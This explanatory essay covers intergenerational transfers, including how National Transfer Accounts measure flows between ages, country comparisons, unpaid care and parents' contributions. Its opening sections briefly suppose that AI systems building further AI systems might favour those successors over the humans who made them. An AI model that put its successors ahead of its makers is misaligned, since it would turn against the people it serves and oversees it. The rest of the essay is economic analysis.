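# Do resources flow from old to young? Intergenerational transfers, the priority of descendants, and what they suggest about AI successors

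## What an intergenerational transfer is and how its direction is defined

An intergenerational transfer is money, goods or time that one age group or generation gives to another without getting anything of equal value in exchange. Examples include a mother feeding her baby and a worker paying taxes that fund a stranger's pension. Economists and demographers study these transfers because almost nobody lives on their own labour from birth to death. Children produce very little, most old people in modern economies consume more than they earn, and working-age adults cover part of the shortfall for both groups.

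An adult in middle life can have a parent and a child who both need help. Does the help go up to the parent or down to the child? And would AI systems that build further AI systems likewise favour their successors over the people who made them? Researchers have written a great deal about the human question, but they use "downward" for several different findings, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

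### What counts as a transfer

Lee and Mason (2011), in *Population Aging and the Generational Economy*, define transfers as flows of cash or goods and services that involve no quid pro quo. They lead the National Transfer Accounts (NTA), a project in which research teams break national income accounts down by age. A transfer need not be motivated by kindness. The NTA *Overview* notes that people make most private transfers voluntarily and public ones because they have to.

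The condition "nothing in return" is hard to apply. A son who pays his mother's rent may be making her a gift, or he may be paying her back for his schooling. Lee and Donehower (2009), in *Private Transfers in Comparative Perspective*, concede that nobody can tell a transfer from an exchange without knowing what both parties wanted and expected, and they call what the accounts record "presumptive transfers". They also sketch a theory in which parents who are poor, or only moderately altruistic, pay for less schooling than would be worthwhile. The child cannot borrow the rest from a bank, so the parents lend it, and the child repays them with support in old age. If this happens often, some apparent transfers to elderly parents are loan repayments.

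Private transfers pass within and between families, while public transfers pass through taxes and state benefits such as pensions, schools and health care. Most private giving never leaves the house. In the four industrial countries that Lee and Donehower compared, transfers between households came to less than 4% of transfers within them, so a study that looks only at money sent to another address misses nearly everything. (Not everything inside the house crosses a generation, either: a good deal of it passes between husband and wife.)

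People also give time, which is harder to count. In *Scoping Review*, Wong, Liao and colleagues (2020) reviewed 75 quantitative studies of family support and sorted the help into financial support, which includes food and furniture as well as money; practical support, such as cooking, nursing or minding a grandchild; and emotional support. The standard national accounts leave out unpaid work, which changes who appears as a giver. According to *Measuring private transfers between generations and gender*, an analysis of Austrian data for 2015, the basic pattern across countries is that men provide more of the taxes and of the bought goods that go to children, and women do most of the unpaid work.

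### Gross flow, net flow and direction

A gross flow is everything that goes one way. The net flow is what goes one way minus what goes the other, and it can be small even when the gross flows are large. According to National Transfer Accounts' *Private Transfers*, people in Japan received 138 trillion yen in private transfers in 2004 and gave 41 billion yen more than that, with the difference going abroad.

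That figure is near zero because transfers given must equal transfers received, as Mason and Lee (2018) point out in *Intergenerational Transfers and the Older Population*. A country's transfers therefore always cancel out, except for those that cross its border. A transfer's direction depends on the ages of the giver and the receiver. Downward transfers go from older to younger people, and upward transfers go from younger to older.

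Lee and Mason determine the direction of transfers for a whole society by comparing the average age of givers with the average age of receivers over one year, weighting each person by the amount given or received. In their figures for Japan, public transfers flowed upward, from an average age of 48.3 to 52.0. Private transfers flowed downward, from an average age of 51.1 to 42.6. The two flows were about the same size, so the much wider age gap in private transfers made Japan's transfers downward overall.

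A broader measure compares the average age at which people earn labour income with the average age at which they consume. On that measure, resources in Japan flow slightly upward, at 45.5 against 46.4. This is consistent with the result from the narrower measure, because the broader one includes savings. An old man who lives on his savings consumes at 80 what he earned at 50, which moves resources upward in age even though nobody has given him anything. A measure of generosity, or even of taxation, therefore has to exclude savings.

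An average also does not show that people in the middle of the age range usually help both the young and the old. In the United States in 2011, by Mason and Lee's figures, people under 25 received about $27,500 each in net transfers, roughly half from the state and half from family. People aged 65 and over received about $13,300 each in net transfers, which is the $15,900 they received from the state minus the $2,600 they gave their families. Even Americans aged 90 and over gave their children about $3,000 a year more than they received from them.

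Per head, the young received about twice as much as the old. In total they received about five times as much ($2.8 trillion against just under $0.6 trillion), because there were 101 million of them and only 41 million people aged 65 and over. A country's net transfers can therefore switch from downward to upward even if every adult treats parents and children exactly as before, because there are now more parents and fewer children. Lee and Mason attribute about two thirds of the variation between countries, on their broader measure, to the age make-up of the population.

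### Three claims that are often run together

Someone who says that resources flow from old to young may mean any of these:

1. The net flow in a society is downward.
2. Each person gives more to their children than to their parents over a lifetime.
3. People put their children first when the needs of children and parents conflict.

None of them implies the others. In a country with generous state pensions, long retirements and few children, the net flow may well be upward because so much tax goes to the old. Yet every worker there may spend far more on her own children than on her own parents. Her taxes mostly support other people's parents. Much of the confusion arises because "generation" means an age group in the national accounts but a place in the family in ordinary speech. A society's net flow can also be downward even if many of its adults have no children and give to their parents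 but to nobody younger.

Lifetime giving is a poor guide to priority, meaning whom a giver helps first when there is not enough for both parent and child. A child needs food and schooling for about twenty years, while a parent may need care for two years or not at all. A woman who would put her mother first will probably still spend much more on her son over her lifetime, because he needs more for longer. Wong and colleagues report that in some studies the middle generation, when it gave support, tended to favour children over parents in both likelihood and amount. These findings don't show whom people would have helped if forced to choose.

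Priority is also the claim that matters most for the question about AI, where the worry is about a system that cannot serve both its successor and its human makers.

### One year against one life

The United Nations' *National Transfer Accounts manual* (2013) describes national accounts of this kind as covering the flows between age groups, typically in a single calendar year. The 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds in such an account were born half a century apart, and the 30-year-olds may not live at 80 as the 80-year-olds do now.

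Lee and Mason warn that a snapshot resembles a real lifetime only when the economy changes little, and that the two differ dramatically under rapid growth. Some East Asian economies grew by around 6% a year per person for two or three decades, so wages doubled almost every ten years. A 75-year-old woman there earned a fraction of what her son earns now. His supporting her this year is weak evidence about whether he will need his own children's support at 75. The problem is smaller when growth is slow. *Changes in intergenerational transfers in the United States from 1961 to 2016*, from the ageing research centre CENIE, plots American labour income by birth cohort, and the curves for people born after 1970 lie on top of one another. For those cohorts, a snapshot of earnings may not mislead very much.

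Lifetime records of giving are scarce, so researchers often add up one year's figures across ages as if they described one person's life. Demographers call this a synthetic cohort estimate. Lee and Donehower used this method to total net private transfers over ages 0 to 19 in 14 countries, and found they were worth between 5 and 13 years of an adult's average labour income. These totals are useful for comparing countries, but they are not amounts that any actual child received.

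Yearly flows also leave out inheritance and the way people's roles change over a lifetime. National Transfer Accounts treats bequests and dowries as transfers of capital, so if a man supports himself until he dies and leaves his house to his daughter, the yearly flows don't include the house. Under a pension scheme in which today's workers pay today's pensioners, money moves upward every year, but each cohort pays when young and draws when old. Lee and Mason caution that an upward flow does not mean that one generation is exploiting another.

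### A household example

In a hypothetical example, a couple with one child and two frail parents spends 10 units on the child and 12 on the parents in an ordinary year. When the couple's income falls, they cut only what they spend on the parents.

| Invented case | Spent on the child | Spent on the two parents | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 10 | 12 | 2 upward |
| Income falls by 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 upward |
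| Income falls by 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 downward |

The couple ranks the child above the parents throughout, but the net flow is upward in the ordinary year and after the small cut, and turns downward only after the larger cut.

The direction also depends on the period measured. If the parents need this help for 4 years and the child for 20, then at ordinary-year rates the couple spends 48 units on the parents and 200 on the child. The net flow is upward in an ordinary year but strongly downward over a lifetime, and we can't tell from either figure who comes first. Even within an ordinary year, the comparison depends on whether we count by generation or by person, because the parents together get 12 units and the child gets 10, but each parent gets only 6.

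The opposite case is also possible. Another couple spends 10 units on a child and 2 on a grandmother's medicine. When money runs short, they cancel the child's summer camp and keep buying the medicine. Their net flow is downward, but the grandmother has priority.

Looking at whose support the couple cuts is a better test of priority than comparing totals, but it is imperfect because the recipients' needs may differ. If the parents in the table have savings and the child has none, the couple may be cutting where it does the least harm, and would protect the parents if the positions were reversed. Isolating priority would require equal need on both sides and a giver who cannot meet both needs, and ordinary households rarely meet those conditions.

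### What each kind of evidence can show

National accounts show whether a society's net flow runs up or down in a given year and how much of it goes through the state, but they group people by age and so cannot match a particular daughter with her own mother. Surveys can, because respondents report who helps whom. The most relevant surveys cover the "sandwich generation", adults with both an ageing parent and children who still depend on them. Of the 75 studies that Wong and colleagues reviewed, 66 were cross-sectional, meaning they observed each family at only one point in time. Only 11 identified the net direction of support, which was more often downward in some studies and more often upward in others.

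Evidence on priority has to come from situations where the interests of old and young conflict. Experimenters can create such a situation by making people choose between an older and a younger recipient. Laws and moral codes sometimes specify whom a person must support first, though these rules are evidence of what a community demands, and its members may not comply.

Models propose causes for the direction of transfers. *The importance of elders*, for example, presents an evolutionary model in which adults "pay forward" to their own children the help their parents gave them before they could fend for themselves. Such a model can show that downward giving would arise and persist under its assumptions. But evolved altruism, a family loan and a sense of duty could all produce the same flow in the accounts, and telling them apart requires evidence from outside the model.

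## National accounts by age: which way resources flow in each country

Ordinary national accounts record how much a country earns, consumes and saves in a year. National Transfer Accounts break these totals down by age. Research teams in more than 60 countries are building such accounts, according to National Transfer Accounts' *Understanding the Generational Economy*. South Korea's statistics office began publishing them as official figures in January 2019. The teams follow common rules, so the results for countries such as Kenya and Germany are, in principle, comparable.

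### From national totals to age profiles

A team begins with national totals for items such as wages, household spending, taxes and pensions. It then uses household surveys and administrative records to work out how much of each total belongs to people of each age. The resulting age profiles give the average amount per person at each age, counting everyone of that age. Labour income at 68, for example, is the total pay of 68-year-olds divided by the number of 68-year-olds, including those who have stopped working. Pay includes employers' contributions and fringe benefits. For the self-employed, Lee and Mason count two thirds of income as pay and one third as a return on capital.

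Multiplying a profile by the number of people at each age and adding up the results should give the national total. Where it doesn't, the team scales the whole profile to match. This assumes that the survey is wrong by the same percentage at every age. If pensioners under-report their income more than young workers do, the scaled profile will still understate pensioners' income relative to young workers'.

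Consumption includes both what people buy and what the state provides. The accounts assign school spending to pupils' ages and divide spending on things like defence equally among everyone. To build Spain's 2022 accounts in *Cuentas generacionales de los miembros de los hogares*, López Laborda, Marín González and colleagues (2026) merged surveys of living conditions and household budgets, then added official data on taxes and public spending. They divided each household's amounts among its members and smoothed the averages for each year of age because the samples were fairly small. Some of the divisions are crude. For example, they split the rental value of an owner-occupied home equally among household members, so a baby is counted as consuming as much housing as her father.

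Transfers within the household are the hardest to measure. Surveys rarely record what a father spends on his daughter's meals, so the team has to infer it. The team divides the household's consumption among its members using fixed weights, which usually give a child less than an adult, then compares each person's share with their income after taxes and benefits. If a member's income is less than their share, the team assumes that members with a surplus made up the difference.

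Two further rules affect which way resources appear to flow. The accounts assume that all household members whose income doesn't cover their consumption draw on the givers in the same proportions. If one parent pays for the grandmother and the other pays for the child, the accounts show both parents paying for both. The accounts also assign all of a household's assets to its head. If a man is listed as household head in a home his father bought, some of the father's living costs may appear as a gift from his son. In *The economic demography of Europe*, a June 2026 presentation of new European accounts, Binder-Hammer describes the estimates of private transfers as highly uncertain.

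### The accounting identity

At every age, what comes in has to equal what goes out:

labour income + asset income + net transfers received = consumption + saving

Rearranging the terms gives the identity at the centre of the method:

consumption − labour income = net public transfers + net private transfers + (asset income − saving)

The left side is the life-cycle deficit, the part of consumption at a given age that people's own work does not cover. The right side lists everything that can cover it. The term in brackets is the asset-based reallocation, which is positive when people spend their asset income or run down their savings, and negative when they save more than their assets bring in.

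Suppose a 70-year-old woman consumes 20 units in a year and earns 4, leaving a deficit of 16. She receives 11 more from the state than she pays in tax and gives 1 to her grandson. Her assets bring in 8, of which she saves 2. Together these flows cover her deficit, since 11 − 1 + 8 − 2 = 16. Her 45-year-old neighbour earns 30 and consumes 18, leaving a surplus of 12 (a deficit of −12), which goes to taxes, his children and savings.

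Saving in these accounts is whatever is left after everything else is counted, so the identity always balances, even when the data are wrong. If a team overstates what older people receive from their families, for example, it will overstate their saving by the same amount.

### The arrow test

Lee and Mason find the direction of flow for a whole country by comparing two averages. The mean age of consumption is an average of all ages, weighted by how much people of each age consume in total. The mean age of labour income is calculated the same way, using labour income as the weight. They draw an arrow from the mean age of labour income to the mean age of consumption. If people earn at 40 on average and consume at 30, the arrow points to a younger age, and resources flow from older to younger people.

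The reasoning behind the test comes from a model of overlapping generations that Paul Samuelson published in 1958, as the United Nations manual explains. The economist Robert Willis later proved that, under certain conditions, the gap between the two ages multiplied by consumption per head equals the amount by which an average person's future consumption will exceed their future earnings from work. Real economies don't meet these conditions exactly, so the result is an approximation.

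In Germany around 2000, people consumed on average 2.7 years later than they earned. Yearly consumption per head was 0.62 times the average yearly labour income of people aged 30 to 49. Multiplying the two gives about 1.7, so the average German's expected future consumption exceeded their expected future earnings by 1.7 years of prime-age labour income. Savings, pensions or relatives would have to cover the difference. In Nigeria the figure was −7.7, because the average Nigerian was young and had most of a working life ahead, with children to support from those earnings.

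### Results for 23 economies

Lee and Mason's 2011 book gives the two mean ages for 23 economies, mostly for years close to 2000. In this table, a positive difference means resources flow downward. The last column shows what the difference would be if each economy kept its own age profiles but had the average age mix of all 23.

| Economy | Mean age of labour income | Mean age of consumption | Difference in years | Difference with a common age structure |
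|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 43.1 | 27.5 | 15.6 | 8.1 |
| Kenya | 36.2 | 24.4 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| Philippines | 38.5 | 27.8 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| Indonesia | 39.2 | 31.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| India | 39.5 | 31.6 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Mexico | 38.6 | 31.1 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Brazil | 39.5 | 32.1 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Costa Rica | 39.4 | 33.3 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Thailand | 39.8 | 34.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Chile | 39.6 | 34.1 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
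| Taiwan | 38.4 | 33.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| South Korea | 39.1 | 34.1 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| China | 39.4 | 34.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Uruguay | 42.4 | 38.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| United States | 44.0 | 41.8 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Finland | 43.5 | 42.7 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Sweden | 44.2 | 43.6 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Spain | 41.3 | 41.1 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Slovenia | 40.6 | 40.8 | −0.2 | 5.3 |
| Hungary | 42.6 | 43.0 | −0.4 | 4.6 |
| Japan | 45.5 | 46.3 | −0.8 | 6.3 |
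| Austria | 39.5 | 41.8 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| Germany | 42.7 | 45.4 | −2.7 | 3.4 |

The flow was downward in 18 of the 23 economies and upward in Germany, Austria, Japan, Hungary and Slovenia. In Finland, Sweden and Spain it was downward by less than a year. The estimates depend on surveys, scaling and household rules, so a gap of two or three months is weak evidence of direction. Slovenia's flow could easily be downward and Spain's upward. The upward flow in Germany and Austria is much clearer.

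A journal article that Lee and Mason published the same year gives slightly different ages. Conversable Economist's *Generational Flip-Flop*, which summarises the article, lists the mean ages of labour income and consumption, respectively, as 35.7 and 23.9 for Kenya, 39.5 and 30 for India, 43.4 and 41.3 for the United States, 45 and 45.8 for Japan, and 42.2 and 44.9 for Germany. Apart from India's, the ages are about half a year below the book's, possibly because the article counts age at the last birthday and the book at the middle of the year of life. Resources flow in the same direction in both versions for all five countries.

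Lee and Mason also include two sets of hunter-gatherer data for comparison. Adults there go on producing more than they consume into old age, and the flow is strongly downward. (The opening chapter of the book has this the wrong way round at one point, apparently by a slip.)

### The same behaviour can give opposite directions

These accounts don't show whether Germans care less about their children than Kenyans do. A hypothetical village has 40 children aged 10, 50 workers aged 40, and 10 old people aged 75. Everyone consumes 1 unit a year, and only the workers earn. The mean age of consumption is 31.5 and the mean age of earning is 40, so resources flow downward, from older to younger people, by an average of 8.5 years.

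Some decades later the village has 20 children, 50 workers and 30 old people. The mean age of consumption is now 44.5, and resources flow upward by 4.5 years, even though the villagers treat each other as they did before. Each child and each old person still receives 1 unit, and each worker still produces 2 units and gives 1 away.

The last column of the table shows the flow in each country if all had the same age structure. It is downward in all 23 economies. The range across countries shrinks from 18.3 years to 6.2, which is part of the basis for Lee and Mason's estimate that age structure accounts for about two thirds of the variation. Kenya and Germany, which were 14.5 years apart, are almost level at 3.6 and 3.4 years downward. Japan moves from slightly upward to 6.3 years downward, well past India and Brazil.

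Much of the gap that remains reflects when people work, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of generosity. With a common age structure, the mean age of labour income ranges from 38.0 in Austria to 46.2 in Nigeria. The mean age of consumption varies only about half as much, from 33.9 in Slovenia and Taiwan to 38.3 in the United States. Austria has the smallest downward gap mainly because Austrians earn early in life, and Japan's gap is large partly because the Japanese earn late.

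Old people's consumption also matters. In the six richest economies, consumption rises strongly after age 45. Lee and Mason find that by age 80, relative to prime-age earnings, it is about two thirds higher than in the six poorest. Public health care explains part of this, and Lee and Mason suggest that living in separate households, which generous pensions make possible, explains some more. But the rich economies also spend more on people under 20, especially on education, which brings the mean age of consumption back down.

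Lee and Mason then applied the United Nations' population projections for 2050 to the existing age profiles. Under these projections, resources would flow strongly upward across Europe, East Asia and Latin America, but still downward in Africa and in South and Southeast Asia, except in Thailand. The calculation assumes that behavior at each age stays the same, though governments may trim pensions, people may retire later, and parents with fewer children may spend more on each of them. It suggests that "resources flow from old to young", a fair description of most countries around 2000, may not be one for much longer, even if families go on doing what they do now.

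### Leaving savings out

The arrow test includes savings as well as transfers, so an upward arrow is weak evidence that the young are supporting the old. If the old give a lot to the young but also save a lot for themselves, the two partly cancel out, so a short arrow can hide large transfers.

To measure transfers alone, Lee and Mason excluded assets and combined public and private transfers for the 17 economies with enough data. They express the results in years of prime-age labour income per person. Transfers ran upward only in Hungary, by 0.5 years of income, and in Austria, by 0.2. They ran downward in the other three exceptions, by about 0.3 in Germany, a little more in Slovenia and 1.4 in Japan. So most of the countries where resources flow upward on the arrow test still gave slightly more to the young than to the old, and savings made their overall flow upward.

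In the United States, transfers alone ran downward, from old to young, by 3.9 years of income. Including savings reduced this to 1.5 years. In Mexico, transfers alone ran downward by 7.5 years of income.

Hungary and Austria may not be the only countries where resources flow from young to old on balance. Sweden and Finland weren't among the 17 economies, and Sweden's public transfers ran upward more strongly than those of any other country in the study. Swedish families would have had to pass down an unusually large amount for a rich European country to outweigh them. However, the yearly figures leave out unpaid care and bequests. Bequests mostly go to younger people, so omitting them understates the downward flow in every country.

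If populations aged as projected and transfer profiles stayed the same, 8 of the 17 economies would have upward transfers in 2050: Germany, Austria, Slovenia, Hungary, Japan, Taiwan, Brazil and, very narrowly, Chile.

### What families give to people over 65

The same identity, applied only to people aged 65 and over, shows what covers the gap between their consumption and their earnings. Families are a major source of support in only a few places. In Lee and Mason's results, net family transfers cover about a third of the gap in Taiwan and Thailand, and about 20% in South Korea. In many other countries the share is close to zero or negative. It is clearly negative in Brazil, Mexico, the United States and Uruguay, where older people give their families more than they receive from them.

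*Taxing reproduction*, a study of 12 European countries in 2010, found that children were net receivers of family money and working-age adults were net givers, while older adults gave about as much as they received.

Families give more to the young than to the old, even where they give the old a lot of support. In Taiwan, the average giver of a private transfer was about 41 and the average receiver about 32. Covering a third of old people's deficit is a burden for Taiwanese families, but raising children costs them more, and in 2000 there were many more children than old people. The share that families cover may not last, because the economies of Taiwan and South Korea grew so fast that the people giving support around 2000 may need less of it in their own old age.

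Older people in the United States rely mostly on their assets. A 2019 study by Mason and Lee, summarised by National Transfer Accounts, found that asset-based reallocations (asset income minus saving) covered 86% of the gap between what 65-year-olds consumed and what they earned from work. Public transfers became steadily more important with age. Together, these two sources allow older Americans to give their families more than they receive from them.

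Brazil is the extreme case. Lee and Mason find that older Brazilians as a group receive pensions that exceed their deficit, and pass the excess to younger family members. Suppose a grandmother consumes 10 units, earns nothing and gets a pension worth 14 after tax. Leaving savings aside, the identity implies family transfers of −4, meaning she gives 4 units to relatives.

The Brazilian accounts date from 1996, when Brazil's population was still fairly young and the country was one of the poorer ones in the study. After adjusting to a common age structure, the average age of people receiving public benefits in Brazil, weighted by amount, was 50, about five years higher than in any other country. Brazil also had the strongest downward family transfers of all 17 economies. Lee and Mason think the two facts are probably linked, and cite the economist Robert Barro's suggestion that when the state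 is very generous to the old, the old respond by giving more to their children.

Part of the link may come from the accounting, though. The accounts assign a pensioner who lives with her grandchildren a fixed share of the household's consumption. If her pension is larger than that share, the difference is counted as giving or saving, even if she spends it on her own medicine. Still, it would be surprising if pensions that large did nothing for the children in the same house, and looking at public transfers alone can mislead. Brazil's public transfers ran upward, but public and private transfers together ran downward by 5.9 years of labour income.

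### Newer accounts for Spain and Europe

Around 2000, resources in Spain flowed only slightly downward, from old to young. The average age of earning was 41.3, and the average age of consuming was 41.1. The population has aged since then, so the direction may well have reversed. Transfers alone were much further from reversing. They flowed downward by 2.1 years of income, and would still flow slightly downward with the population projected for 2050 if the age profiles stayed the same.

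López Laborda and colleagues find that Spain in 2022 had the usual pattern of deficits in childhood and old age, with a surplus in between. Young people rely on transfers within the household to consume, pensions are the most important public cash benefit, and assets matter more at older ages. Their accounts cover only flows into and out of households, a narrower scope than the United Nations' version, so small differences from older Spanish figures may come from the method.

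*Intergenerational transfers and the demographic challenge* (Almunia and García-Guzmán, 2026) covers only taxes and public benefits in Spain, using 2024 data. The average person's net contribution peaks at about €11,000 a year around age 50. By 70, the average person receives about €16,000 a year more than they pay. 41% of the population pay in more than they get out.

If taxes and benefits at each age stayed as they were in 2024, someone born that year would receive about €140,000 more from the state over their lifetime than they paid, in present value. The state can't do this for every generation indefinitely, because somebody has to pay for it. Almunia and García-Guzmán could assign 85% of taxes and spending by age, and that portion already left a shortfall of 1.9% of GDP in 2024.

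They then applied the method of the village example to Spain, keeping the 2024 profiles but using the population expected in 2050. The shortfall grew to between 6.1% and 8.5% of GDP, depending on migration. Under different assumptions about pensions, health care and income tax, the central estimate fell from 6.8% to 3.2%, so the shortfall depends a good deal on policy as well as on the number of old people. The study leaves out family transfers, so it cannot show which way resources flow in Spain as a whole.

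Averages by age also hide large differences between people of the same age. Among Spaniards aged 30 to 54, those with higher education pay in about €15,900 a year more than they receive, while those who did not finish lower secondary school pay in only €2,500 more. The claim that the middle-aged support the old therefore applies mostly to those who are better paid.

The European accounts that Binder-Hammer presented use Eurostat data to show how taxes, benefits and private transfers turn income from work and assets into disposable income. He concludes that who is worse off depends more on parental status than on age, because families with children have the lowest disposable income after deducting what parents pass on to their children. Comparing workers with pensioners therefore combines two very different groups of workers, those with children and those without.

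He also compares employment income in 2008 and 2023. In all of the eight countries he lists except Lithuania, people aged 25 to 39 did worse than people aged 40 to 59. In Italy the younger group's income fell by 16% and the older group's by 8%. In France the younger group's income did not change, while the older group's rose by 16%. Employment and income after 60 rose in every country.

These changes affect the arrow test because the mean age of labour income rises when earnings shift towards older workers. The flow then becomes more downward or less upward. Later retirement and a fall in young people's wages both have this effect, so a country can move towards the "old to young" side of the table partly because its young workers are earning less.

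## Adding unpaid care and inheritance, and separating the family from the state

If a mother sends her two-year-old son to a private nursery, National Transfer Accounts record the fee as a transfer from her to him. If she stays at home to look after him, the accounts record only her lower earnings.

National Time Transfer Accounts add the unpaid work. Teams have produced estimates for more than 30 countries, according to the *National Time Transfer Accounts Manual*, which UN DESA, the United Nations' economic and social department, published in December 2024. These estimates suggest that the health care and schooling families buy make up only about half of what they invest in a child.

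### From diaries to money

Researchers measure unpaid work with time-use surveys. *Reallocation of resources between generations and genders* (Zannella 2015), a study of Italy in 2008, uses one that covered 44,606 people in 18,250 households. Respondents wrote down in their own words what they had done over the previous 24 hours. An activity counts as work if you could pay someone else to do it for you, so cooking and driving a child to school count, but sleeping doesn't.

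The researcher then values each hour at a wage and decides who benefited, since the diaries record only who did the work. Studies assign child care to the children in the household, and most divide general housework equally among everyone who lives there. Zannella instead estimated each age group's share of housework from how a household's total hours vary with its members' ages. A person's net time transfer is the value of the work they receive minus the value of the work they do. Because people can't save time for later and the state doesn't distribute it, the total value of time given within families must equal the total value received.

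In a hypothetical household of a mother, a father and a baby, the mother does 3 hours of child care and 3 hours of housework a day, and the father does neither. At €10 an hour, her work is worth €60. The baby receives all €30 of the child care, and the three share the €30 of housework equally. So the mother transfers €40 a day to a younger person and €10 to the father, and keeps €10 for herself.

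The rules are weakest for help given to other households. The Austrian estimates in *Measuring private transfers between generations and gender* spread this housework evenly over the whole population. If a daughter cleans for her mother, who lives separately, the estimates assign babies and students the same share of that help as the mother. This understates upward giving, but the error can't be very large if *Taxing reproduction* is right that only about 5% of time transfers in Europe pass between households.

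The choice of wage matters more. A researcher can use the pay of someone who does that job, such as a nanny or a cleaner, one average wage for all tasks, or what the person could have earned in the same hour. The last method values an hour of child care by a surgeon far above an hour by a cashier. Most of these studies use the pay for the job, which usually gives the lowest total. The estimates for Austria used minimum wages for housekeepers and child-care workers, which valued child care slightly below housework.

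Folbre and Yoon, who worked with American time diaries, point out that it is hard to find a market substitute for work that carries strong emotion and depends on knowing the particular child. They also note that parents spend much of their time on call, without direct contact with the child. The European estimates leave out this supervision, so they count no care when a parent is asleep in the next room, although a babysitter would charge for the night.

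All of these wages measure what it would cost to replace the work, which may differ from what the giver sacrifices to do it. Parents tend to value time with their children more than time spent on other housework, so an afternoon at the playground can be worth €40 in the accounts even if the parent sacrifices nothing.

### Children and older people in ten countries

*Pro-elderly welfare states within pro-child societies* (Gál, Vanhuysse and Vargha, 2016) gives the fullest comparison of children and older people. It combines both kinds of accounts for Austria, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom around 2005. It defines children and older people as those who used more than they produced, counting paid and unpaid work together, instead of fixing the age groups in advance. On average, these were people up to 25 and people aged 60 and over.

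The table gives net transfers per head in a year, as a percentage of the average labour income of people aged 30 to 49.

| What is counted | Children | Older people | Children's amount relative to older people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 15 | 37 | 0.39 |
| State and family money | 39 | 34 | 1.14 |
| State, family money and unpaid work | 73 | 31 | 2.35 |

States gave older people about two and a half times as much per head as they gave children. Adding family money put children slightly ahead, and adding unpaid work brought their total to more than double that of older people. Older people's total falls at each step because they give their families more money and more work than they get back.

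Children receive more whatever wages are used to value unpaid work, because they are already ahead when that work is valued at zero. The wages do affect the size of their lead. Halving every wage would lower the ratio from 2.35 to about 1.7, and doubling every wage would raise it to about 3.8.

Care for babies accounts for much of the difference. In the first year of life, a European child received unpaid work worth more than a year of an adult's average labour income. This fell to nearly 60% of a year's income at age 5 and to about a fifth at 15, by which time parents were spending more money than time on the child. Older people gave more time than they received until 79, and even after 80 they never received more than 6% of a year's income. These averages include many people in good health, so they are a poor guide to what a frail parent needs.

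Children received more than older people in each of the ten countries, including Austria and Hungary, the only two where money transfers alone went from young to old in Lee and Mason's figures for around 2000. The Austrian accounts for 2015 show how unpaid work can reverse the direction. People under 25 received about €14,600 each in net transfers, €6,300 from the state and €8,300 from family. People aged 60 and over received about €17,100 each, €17,700 from the state minus €600 they gave their families. The under-25s also received unpaid work worth €31 billion, or roughly €14,000 each, which puts them well ahead of the older group.

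These amounts are per head, but Zannella's totals for Italy also reflect the number of people at each age. In the market economy, young Italians consumed €201 billion more than they earned in 2008, and older Italians consumed €263 billion more than they earned. Adding unpaid work raised the gap for the young to €274 billion and cut it for the old to €243 billion, so the gap for the young became the larger one.

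Even with unpaid care counted, population ageing may reverse the downward flow. Zannella applied the same age profiles, including unpaid work, to the populations expected in 2030 and 2050. The projected gap for the old is again larger than the gap for the young by 2030, and by 2050 it reaches €431 billion, against €256 billion for the young. Older Italians cover part of their gap from their own assets, so not all of it falls on others.

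### Parents and everyone else

*Taxing reproduction* estimates what parents and other adults contribute over a working life, roughly from age 25 to 61, in 12 European countries around 2010. A parent here is anyone who lives with at least one of their own children. The first four columns of figures show parents' net contributions in years of average labour income at ages 30 to 49, and the last two show the ratio of parents' contributions to other adults'.

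| Country | Taxes minus benefits | Family money | Unpaid work | All three | Ratio to other adults, taxes minus benefits | Ratio to other adults, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 5.4 | 5.5 | 8.9 | 19.8 | 0.87 | 3.17 |
| Sweden | 4.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 18.5 | 0.84 | 2.99 |
| Spain | 4.7 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 16.7 | 0.89 | 2.95 |
| France | 4.2 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 17.1 | 0.71 | 2.85 |
| Germany | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 0.69 | 2.61 |
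| Belgium | 5.9 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 0.88 | 2.49 |
| United Kingdom | 3.5 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 16.7 | 0.52 | 2.43 |
| Poland | 5.4 | 4.6 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 0.69 | 2.32 |
| Lithuania | 6.4 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 16.6 | 0.99 | 2.28 |
| Bulgaria | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 16.1 | 0.73 | 2.20 |
| Estonia | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 15.9 | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Latvia | 5.4 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 13.4 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| All 12 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 17.5 | 0.73 | 2.66 |

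Counting only taxes and benefits, parents contribute 0.73 times as much as other adults. Adding family money raises the ratio to 1.49, and adding unpaid work raises it to 2.66. Adults who don't live with children of their own make 98% of their contribution through the state, so the downward flow inside European families comes almost entirely from parents with children at home.

Finland and Sweden have the highest ratios even though they provide generous child care. Public child care changes the form of what parents give more than the amount. A Swedish mother who goes back to work spends fewer hours caring for her child, but she pays more tax, which helps to pay for the nursery. The method also explains part of the Nordic lead, because it values parents' unpaid hours at the wages of care workers, who are relatively well paid in the Nordic countries.

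The 2.66 ratio overstates the gap between people who have children and people who never do. The calculation is another synthetic cohort estimate, and its typical parent has a child at home for her whole working life. A real mother whose last child leaves when she is 50 is counted among the "other adults" for the rest of her career. The ratio is better read as a comparison between adults who live with their children and adults who don't.

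### Mothers and fathers

Over a working life, mothers in the 12 countries gave unpaid work worth 11.6 years of average labour income, and money worth 1.2 years. Fathers gave unpaid work worth 2.7 years and money worth 11.2. Their total contributions to the family were close, at 12.8 years for mothers and 13.9 for fathers. Fathers also paid much more in net taxes, so they contributed more overall, but *Taxing reproduction* warns that the gap would shrink or disappear if every hour of unpaid work were valued at the same average wage.

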